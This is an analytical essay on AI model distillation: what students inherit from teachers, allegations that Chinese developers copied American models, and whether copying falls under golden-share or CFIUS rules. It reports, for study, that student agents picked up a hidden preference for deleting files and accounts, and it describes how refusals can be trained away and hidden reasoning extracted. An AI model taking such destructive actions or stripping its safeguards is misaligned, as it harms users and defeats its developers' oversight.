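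Busbridge and colleagues then compared distillation with ordinary training on text. Distillation produces a better student as long as the student's data or computing power stays below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Beyond the threshold, ordinary training catches up and eventually produces the better model, since the teacher's errors don't limit it. If the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is better even below the threshold.

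That last condition normally counts against distillation, but it doesn't hold back a copier, who pays only for the outputs of a teacher that somebody else has already trained. By this account, distillation can save a rival a lot of computing power, but it won't give a rival with ample data and chips a better general model than ordinary training eventually would.

The scaling law is limited evidence about copying through an API, because the students saw the teacher's full probabilities, not just its text. The study also measured how well the students predicted web text, and a small difference in that could hide a large difference in reasoning ability. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that distillation saves the most on reasoning.

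### What the outputs do not supply

Busbridge and colleagues trained their students from scratch, but the students that learned from a teacher's written outputs had all already learned a great deal in pre-training. Gudibande and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with larger base models, while more imitation data helped little. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and no set of outputs that a customer could plausibly collect would replace that training. However, the Qwen and Llama models used as students in these experiments are free to download, so a copier needs a strong base model but doesn't have to build one.

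How much computing power a copier needs depends on the method. Almost any company could obtain the seven chip-hours that s1 took. Reinforcement learning takes far more, because the student has to generate huge numbers of attempts, and DeepSeek wrote that it requires "enormous computational power" even for small models. A copier that wants to compete commercially also needs enough chips to run the finished model for its customers.

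Outputs also don't include the developer's engineering knowledge. *Interaction Scaling* trained the same student on the same 37 examples but cut the teacher's reasoning off at different lengths. With no reasoning, the student solved 6% of 18 hard tasks. It solved 11% with up to 1,000 characters of reasoning, 44% with up to 1,500, and only 17% with up to 3,000. Eighteen tasks is a small test, but solving 8 instead of 3 is a large difference for a single setting, and the teacher's outputs don't show which length works best. Outputs don't reveal the developer's failed experiments either. DeepSeek lists two approaches it tried and abandoned, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers. Someone who had only R1's outputs might have spent months on both.

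A student model also doesn't inherit its teacher's rate of improvement. When the developer releases a better model, the copier has to collect new outputs or make progress independently. DeepSeek's paper describes distillation as economical and effective, but says further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Whether safeguards pass to the student

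A student model inherits some of its teacher's safeguards along with its abilities, which might make a government worry less about copying. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models trained on more of ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text, because the models had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

This works only if the training data contain refusals. A copier that asks about maths and programming will see very few, and it can delete any it collects. It also holds the student's weights, so it can train the refusals away later. In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that ability is generally easier to copy than the controls around it, though they report no experiments.

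Many safeguards are systems that run separately from the model, on the developer's computers, and check requests and replies. *DeepSeek-R1* reports tests of one such system using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% when DeepSeek's risk control system was switched on. A student trained on R1's answers would lack that system unless its new owner built one.

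### Traits hidden in the data

A student model can also inherit traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experimenters told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining replies became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

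An ability can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of this skill to a student through answers to unrelated prompts. The student began at about 27% accuracy and gained 16.8 percentage points, or 32.5 in a variant of the experiment. If this happened generally, a copier could obtain abilities it had never sampled, and the distinction between sampled and unsampled tasks would matter much less.

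But that student was built on the same base model as its teacher. When the researchers used a different base model, the student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had no special skill. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "love cats" shifts a model's internal numbers in a particular direction, which slightly changes the digits it writes. A student with the same weights can match those digits by adopting the same shift, but in a different model the corresponding shift explains them much less well.

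Other results are less clear-cut. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites earlier work in which traits passed between model families more easily through ordinary language, which is what a copier collects, than through numbers.

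Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between identical models. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

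The most worrying results come from Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher to favour deleting files and accounts, collected its plans for harmless tasks, and discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous situations, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of this increase came from the format of the data, since students of a similar teacher trained to prefer reversible actions did so in 6.9%. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, and all the students used LoRA, so the objection from Nief and colleagues may apply.

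When the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, the average was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the untrained student. One of the three runs ended at 3.6%, well below the untrained student. This pairing is closer to the situation of a copier with its own base model. A rival that distils a closed model is therefore unlikely to pick up much of its hidden traits, good or bad, but nobody could rule this out by reading the training data. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the student's behaviour instead.

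## The allegations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Experiments can show how much a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, but not whether a particular company has trained on them. American developers and officials have accused at least eight Chinese companies of doing so. They usually claim that the company obtained a model's outputs against the owner's rules, that it trained its own model on those outputs, and that this training explains how good its model is.

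One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company might use a false account to compare a rival's model with its own, and never train on the answers. It might also train on a rival's outputs without opening any account, because people post chatbot conversations online, which is where Gudibande and colleagues got the ones they used. And the training might achieve little, as it did for the early imitations of ChatGPT.

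Showing that a rival obtained an American model's outputs takes different evidence from showing that those outputs explain the rival's success. An American developer has records of its accounts and requests, so it can often tell who obtained outputs, but it normally can't see what a rival does with them afterwards. To find out whether the outputs explain the rival's success, the rival would have to train the same model without them and compare the two, and no one else is in a position to do that.

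Using false accounts breaks a developer's terms even if the outputs are useless. But a government with a special share would care most about whether the outputs improved the rival's model, because otherwise it has lost nothing it wanted to protect.

### Evidence that the companies obtained outputs

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had apparently trained V3, the model R1 is built on, for about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. A week after the release, technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in value.

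On 29 January, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that the previous autumn, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and the link to DeepSeek was unconfirmed, but the timing is suggestive because DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within a few months of the activity.

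OpenAI was cautious in public. It told Semafor that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models (*OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek (OODA Loop, *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model*), but declined to give details, according to investingLive's (2025) account of the same report. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" on television but didn't describe any of it.

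OpenAI was more specific a year later, in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically obtain outputs for distillation. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times added that OpenAI had found networks of unauthorised resellers.

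The memo is reasonably good evidence about access because it describes employees, methods and a purpose. It is weaker evidence about R1 because OpenAI was mostly describing how DeepSeek was preparing later models. Public discussion blurred this distinction. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, called the memo new evidence of distillation.

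Google also reported an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The most detailed account came from Anthropic on 23 February. Of the 16 million exchanges it reported, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so any use by these developers would have broken its rules, whatever they did with the answers.

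Anthropic compared IP addresses, infrastructure and metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request) to work out who was behind the accounts. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used their metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases.

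*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, an American think tank that supports action against distillation, warns that the counts are allegations by providers and that nobody has independently verified them. The totals are probably less reliable than the attributions. The accused companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. Anthropic says that one service mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so a provider could easily count some requests toward the wrong company's total.

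DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. When the White House made similar accusations in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A general denial doesn't rebut findings about particular employees and accounts. Two competing American developers have reported such findings about DeepSeek, and several of the accused companies probably did obtain outputs against the rules.

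### Evidence that they trained on the outputs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. This account has more evidence about training, partly because some of the developers used Claude to help with that training.

SenseTime is the clearest case. Anthropic says the company bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from vendors, who had collected them through apps and routing services. It says SenseTime then used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If this is right, Anthropic saw the training itself through SenseTime's requests to Claude. SenseTime didn't need an account to buy the transcripts, so a rule that only governs accounts would not have covered those purchases.

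Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered. A program can easily extract this tagged reasoning from a reply and save it as training data. Anthropic says Alibaba collected the reasoning this way and used it for versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models, but doesn't explain how it traced the data to those versions.

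Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, thought they were asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person.

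Forwarding a request requires no training, so Moonshot's customers got Claude's ability immediately, under another name, and anyone who judged Kimi by those replies was judging Claude. But Anthropic says that Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Claude's replies contained only a coded reference to the hidden reasoning. Moonshot saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

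According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same in July 2026. It picked out users who reached its models through certain coding tools and forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days, about 80 times the number in its February disclosure. The count includes exchanges that only served customers and weren't used for training, so it overstates the number of training examples by an unknown amount.

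None of this shows how DeepSeek trained the original R1, which had come out a year and a half earlier. Anthropic's February post doesn't date DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges either. The best evidence about R1 is DeepSeek's own longer account of its training, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in the journal Nature in September 2025. Independent reviewers examined the paper before publication, and their reports accompany it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to their comments, DeepSeek clarified the kinds of data it had used.

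The fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek pre-trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and added no synthetic data (text generated by models for training). DeepSeek had noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it acknowledged that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denied intentionally including OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown phase, the last part of pre-training.

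If that is accurate, V3 did train on OpenAI's outputs, but only because other people had put them on the web. The denial also covers only pre-training, whereas a rival's reasoning would probably be most useful to a copier in the later stages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes those stages using DeepSeek's published material. In them, R1 trained first on worked reasoning from an experimental model called R1-Zero "and from other sources", and later on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The statement about web pages and e-books does not cover these examples.

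Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and noted that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve the model. But external data can come from many places, including datasets open to anyone, so this doesn't show that the data came from OpenAI. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary with a fairer complaint about the Nature paper, which is that it doesn't disclose its training data clearly. As long as the data stay private, DeepSeek's account is no easier to check than Anthropic's logs.

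The evidence that Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs in 2026 is fairly strong, if Anthropic has described its records correctly. The evidence that DeepSeek deliberately trained the first R1 on OpenAI's outputs is circumstantial.

### The dates in the agencies' advisory

The American government appeared to fill this gap on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

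The entry on DeepSeek lists twelve American models that the company allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was public by mid-2025.

DeepSeek has released several versions of both models under the same names, so later versions might explain the discrepancy. The table lists the main releases in order.

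| Date | DeepSeek release | American release on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3, first update | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1, update | |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2, experimental version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
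| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The original V3 and R1 came out before all the Claude, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 models on the list. Of the listed models, only OpenAI's older ones could have been sources for the R1 that drew attention in January 2025.

The updated R1 of May 2025 could have used Claude 3.7 or an early version of Gemini 2.5, and FDD mentions that some developers suspected it drew on Gemini. But it came out more than two months before GPT-5 and four months before Sonnet 4.5, so it can't have learned from either.

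Later versions of V3 solve part of the problem. V3.1 appeared two weeks after GPT-5, which left little time but perhaps enough for some final fine-tuning, and the finished V3.2 appeared two months after Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek would then have collected the outputs in the second half of 2025. "Mid-2025" might include GPT-5's release in the first week of August, but not Sonnet 4.5's on 29 September.

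So either the end date or the list must be wrong. The agencies may have combined a list of everything DeepSeek used up to the end of 2025 with the dates of an earlier campaign, which would be a careless but not serious mistake. The entry on Moonshot has similar flaws. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is a nickname for the first, and it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download.

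These errors don't show that DeepSeek is innocent. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and their general finding agrees with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the entry on DeepSeek only lists models and abilities, with no counts or sample requests. Because the list of models contains an impossible date, it can't establish which outputs went into which version of R1 or V3.

### What the outputs would have cost

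The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the distilled data. Anthropic's counts make it possible to estimate what that data might have cost to buy.

Suppose the average reply was 2,000 tokens long and output cost $15 per million tokens. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted would then contain 32 billion output tokens and cost about $480,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 would contain 300 million and cost about $4,500. The table applies the same assumptions to each of Anthropic's counts, most of which are lower bounds.

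| Developer | When | Exchanges | Cost on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | $390,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | $12,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | $4.5 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | $690,000 |
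| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | $102,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | $363,000 |

The true figures could be quite different. Long programming tasks can produce far more than 2,000 tokens, some models cost more than $15 per million, and the estimate leaves out the charge for input. But the companies may also have paid much less than the list price. Anthropic says that proxy services used stolen cards and credentials, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies shared premium subscriptions between teams of developers. Even if the estimate for DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges is ten times too low, they would have cost only $45,000.

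An AI developer can easily afford these sums, so price is not much of an obstacle to copying. Cheap outputs can still be valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues made large gains with 1,000 examples chosen from about 59,000. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had been available when it fine-tuned R1, and all had been suitable, they would have made up almost a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used.

Not all of the exchanges were worked solutions, however. Anthropic says that Claude graded answers in some and, in others, rewrote replies about dissidents and party leaders to suit Chinese censorship. 300 million tokens is also only about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, so the exchanges could have helped only with particular skills.

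The agencies' complaint about the $5.6 million could therefore mean two things. They may mean that the figure leaves out what DeepSeek paid for outputs. That omission is probably small, since even 10 billion tokens would have cost $150,000 at this price, less than 3% of the total. Or they may mean that the figure leaves out what DeepSeek would have had to spend to develop the same abilities without American models. That amount could be very large, but only if distillation explains those abilities.

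### Kimi K3 and the two-week window

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to infer how a model was trained from what it can do. On 22 July 2026, a week after K3's release, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. Officials alleged a large, covert distillation campaign against American models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model.

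*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers rejected the accusation, saying officials had offered no evidence. Some pointed to K3's technical innovations as another explanation for its performance. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, attacked the timeline. Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation would mean that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days, which Xian sarcastically called a world record.

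Xian's date for Fable is questionable. Anthropic announced the model for general use on 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which would make the window 36 days. It isn't clear why the two dates differ. Either way, Xian is right that nobody could have built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs in the time available. Pre-training alone normally takes longer, and DeepSeek apparently needed about two months to train V3.

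But Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 earlier and fine-tuned it on Fable's outputs at the end. Fine-tuning can be quick. Muennighoff and colleagues took 26 minutes, though their model was much smaller than K3. Collecting the data can be quick too. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign drew nearly 3 million exchanges from Claude in a day at its peak. The timeline is therefore a good argument against the idea that Fable explains most of K3's ability, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained on some of Fable's outputs.

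The agencies repeated the claim in their advisory and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's own report, published two days later, doesn't really support this. It says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because Anthropic's safeguards interfered with questions about hacking.

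The agencies may know about traffic that Anthropic missed, but Anthropic is in the best position to know who used its model and has every reason to report a theft of its most valuable product. Its account suggests a more modest accusation, that Moonshot drew on Opus in the months before K3's release. Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges from May to July is consistent with this, since some must have come before 15 July if the campaign ran even roughly evenly. But the figure doesn't show how much the exchanges improved K3.

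### How much of the ability distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development.

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is some evidence, because Alibaba is unlikely to have collected 151 million exchanges if the first few million had been useless. But the size of a campaign mainly shows how much a company wanted the outputs. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help write its internal software and advance its research on model design, as any programmer might with a capable assistant. Such help could improve Qwen without any training on Claude's answers.

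Anthropic also cites its own experiments, in which distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. These results make a large effect plausible, but they don't measure distillation's effect on Qwen or Kimi, whose developers have their own engineers, data and base models.

DeepSeek's Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes another way to get a reasoning model. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning on problems that a program could check. At each of 10,400 steps, it attempted 32 questions 16 times each, so it learned from about 5.3 million attempts. This method needs no worked solutions, but the base model has to be good enough to solve some of the problems. The paper concludes that the essentials are hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing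 power. R1's strength in maths is therefore not, by itself, a sign of copying.

The White House had taken a more moderate view before the K3 dispute. In a memo of 23 April 2026, its science office said that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* reports that the memo also said the copies perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. This earlier view agrees better with the experiments, in which students came close to their teachers mainly on sampled tasks.

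The timing of China's progress provides a rough check on the stronger claims. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. In its comparison, which uses approximate values read from a chart, the gap was 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025, the gap had grown to about 9 points. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

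The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, near the end of the period in which the gap closed, and the gap widened again during most of 2025. If distillation were the main cause of China's progress, we might expect the gap to have narrowed fastest during the campaigns. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the campaigns may have begun before anyone noticed them, American developers also sped up in 2025, and the gap might have been wider still without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

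An accused company could do a lot to settle the matter by letting independent auditors inspect its fine-tuning data, or by training a smaller version of its model with and without the disputed examples and publishing the difference. American developers could also let auditors examine their logs. Until one side does so, a reasonable guess is that distillation gave several Chinese models of 2026 a useful improvement in reasoning and programming, on top of a base that their developers had mostly built themselves.

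## Whether copying from outputs counts as a transaction

Suppose the accusations are true, and several companies improved their models by training them on Claude's outputs against Anthropic's rules. If a government had held a special share in Anthropic, could it have used its veto? The argument that it could not runs as follows:

1. The holder of a special share can use its veto only when a trigger occurs.
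2. Every trigger is a dealing by the developer in its shares, assets or rights.
3. Unauthorised distillation involves no such dealing by the developer.
4. Therefore the veto never becomes available.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of the premises are too strong as they stand.

### What can trigger a veto

A veto needs a trigger, because there must be something to refuse. A government may have other rights that don't depend on a trigger. In U.S. Steel, it appoints a director who could ask the board about copying at any time, but one director can't normally block anything alone. A company that plans a merger has to ask for consent, so the holder of the share hears about it in advance. But nobody asks for consent to covert copying, and the developer may discover it only after the copier has saved the outputs.

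Some triggers are not dealings in shares, assets or rights. U.S. Steel, for example, needs consent to cut salaries or to let its average price fall too far. The triggers in the illustrative clause are all such dealings, namely transfers of control, disposals of weights, exclusive or unlimited licences, and mergers or moves abroad.

A weaker version of the premise, that every trigger is something the company itself does or fails to do, also holds for U.S. Steel. This is enough for the argument, provided that no trigger describes what a developer does or fails to do while someone copies its model. A government could add such a trigger, but neither the U.S. Steel charter nor the illustrative clause has one.

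### Thousands of small transactions

The claim that the developer takes part in no transaction is harder to defend, because access to an API is a paid contract. The customer accepts the developer's terms and pays for the right to send requests and use the replies. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its February disclosure, and each presumably involved a contract of this kind, so on this view the copying consisted of about 24,000 transactions. If a reply costs about three cents, as estimated earlier, these transactions were very small, averaging about $20 worth of output per account.

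This objection is correct but limited, so the premise has to be narrowed to say that unauthorised distillation involves no dealing that conveys the model. Someone might reply that the small contracts together convey the model. Adding up makes sense for shares, because each one is a fraction of a company's ownership. If a buyer used 24,000 nominees to buy a small stake in Anthropic each, the stakes could add up to control of the company.

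However, a model's replies aren't fractions of the model, because even sixteen million of them contain none of its weights. The copy's training happens after the sale, and the developer has no part in it.

Together, the replies can give a customer some of the model's ability, which is what the government wanted to protect. The disagreement is therefore about whether a trigger should describe what changes hands or what the recipient can do afterwards. Drafters normally choose what changes hands, because both parties can identify it when they sign, whereas nobody can tell from a $20 contract what the customer will be able to do a year later. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet signs the same contract as one building a rival model, so a trigger based on the contract alone would require the government's consent for both.

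### Five ways of copying under the illustrative clause

A copier can get a model's outputs in several ways, and the developer does not always have a contract with anyone involved in the copying.

| How the copier gets the outputs | Developer's contract | Other contract or sale | Closest limb of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer breaks the terms | With the copier | None | Unlimited licence |
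| Fraudulent accounts, through resellers | With a reseller or a false customer | Reseller and copier | Unlimited licence, or supply of weights |
| Transcripts bought from vendors | Only with the original users | Vendor and copier | None |
| Outputs found on the open web | Only with the original users | None | None |
| A rival forwards its users' requests | With the rival, usually under false names | Rival and its users | Unlimited licence |

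The first case is a company that opens an account in its own name, accepts a rule against training a competing model on the replies, and trains one anyway. The rule limits the company's licence, even though the government could argue that a customer who may buy as many tokens as it likes has an unlimited one. The developer never granted the use that broke the rule. Forbidding distillation therefore helps a developer keep its customer accounts outside the clause, whether or not the customers obey.

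The NSA, CISA and FBI list several kinds of reseller that can sit between a developer and a user: cloud providers, aggregators that automatically hide details about the user, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Most of these don't change what the developer has granted. Cloud providers may be different, because a developer may have to give them a copy of the weights to have its model run on their computers. The illustrative clause requires consent for that, so before agreeing, the government could ask how the provider checks its customers. But it would have this opportunity only once, perhaps long before the copying began, and the copying itself would not trigger the clause again.

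Anthropic alleges that vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of conversations with Claude. If so, this was an ordinary sale with a buyer, a seller and presumably a price, but Anthropic had no part in it. The words "directly or indirectly" in the clause don't cover this sale, because they apply to a developer that acts through somebody else, and these vendors were acting for themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls such purchases an "elusive vector" and suggests that direct attacks may be simpler to stop.

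A company can collect outputs from the open web without a sale, and could easily do so without knowing it, as may have happened with DeepSeek's V3. In that case, there would have been no proposal to bring to the government.

A rival that forwards its users' requests to the developer's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, comes closest to having the model itself. Commercially, this resembles an unlimited licence to resell the model. But the developer granted only accounts, and didn't knowingly give them to the rival. The developer can also end forwarding by closing the accounts, which wouldn't undo distillation.

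Even if a court found some of these accounts void for breaching the clause, the clause gives the government no rights over the copier's model. The copier might have to delete the text it had saved, but its model would already have learned from that text.

### What the American investment committee can review

Statutes on foreign investment might work better, because they bind the buyer as well as the company. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security. It has jurisdiction only over a "covered transaction". Leaving real estate aside, the Treasury Department's regulations recognise four kinds:

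- a transaction that could give a foreign person control of a U.S. business;
- a smaller investment in certain sensitive businesses, including those that develop critical technologies, if it gives the foreign investor access to important non-public technical information, a seat or observer on the board, or a part in certain decisions;
- a change in an existing investor's rights that could have either of these results;
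- any other transaction or arrangement whose structure someone designed or intended to evade the law.

Control means the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". Such matters include selling its principal assets, closing its research facilities, appointing its senior managers and deciding how it treats confidential technical information. A person can hold this power through contracts as well as ordinary shares. The definition also mentions special shares, so a foreign government with a golden share in an American developer might control it. However, a veto over the sale of substantially all the developer's assets isn't enough by itself to give control.

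A distiller has no such power. It may learn a great deal from Claude, but it can't make Anthropic sell anything, hire anyone or change a policy. Anthropic might tighten its rules in response to the copying, but that would still be Anthropic's decision.

The worked examples in the Treasury Department's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* and the neighbouring rules show that much else falls outside the definition. A foreign company can contract to buy an American manufacturer's annual production of armoured personnel carriers, or take a licence to make them itself with technology the manufacturer developed, without entering a covered control transaction. If CFIUS can't review this openly agreed transfer of the ability to make a product, it can hardly review an attempt to learn that ability from purchased products.

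In another example, a foreign company buys a U.S. business's proprietary software and nothing else. The department doesn't count the software as a business, so the purchase isn't covered. It would be covered if the buyer also took the customer lists, branding, trademarks and domain names. By the same reasoning, a developer's sale of only a copy of its weights to a foreign company probably wouldn't be a covered control transaction that CFIUS could review. Export controls might still prevent the sale. The illustrative clause is stricter than the federal rules on this point, because it requires consent before the developer supplies its weights to anyone.

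We shouldn't rely too heavily on the examples. Each assumes that no other facts matter, and the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) says they don't alter the meaning of the rules.

The rules on smaller investments seem closer to distillation because they concern access to technical information, but they apply only to someone who acquires equity, or something that could become equity, and a distiller acquires neither. They cover information that is outside the public domain and necessary to develop a critical technology, including processes, techniques and methods. Someone might argue that a hidden reasoning trace fits this description. But even if a foreign fund owned 1% of a developer and also distilled its model, the fund would get the outputs through its API accounts, not through its investment.

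The government's best chance of treating copying as a transaction is the rule against evasion, which does not require equity or control. The copiers went to great lengths to hide who they were. The rule also treats anyone who participates in an evasive arrangement as a party to it, so it could include the resellers. Senator John Cornyn's remarks to a Senate committee about his 2018 reform of CFIUS give some support for a broad reading, because distillation looks very much like the "back door" he described. He said foreign investors should not be able to get through it what they cannot get through the "front door".

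However, the rule concerns evasion of the investment law, whereas the false accounts evaded Anthropic's restrictions on who may use Claude. In both of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreign company secretly gives money to an American, who buys shares on its behalf. If the company bought the shares openly, CFIUS could review the purchase. But a foreign company that distilled Claude openly would be buying text through an API, which CFIUS couldn't review.

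It probably makes no difference if a rival turned to distillation because it expected CFIUS to block a purchase. Similarly, someone who cycles to work to avoid a high fuel tax is not evading it.

### The provision that Congress dropped

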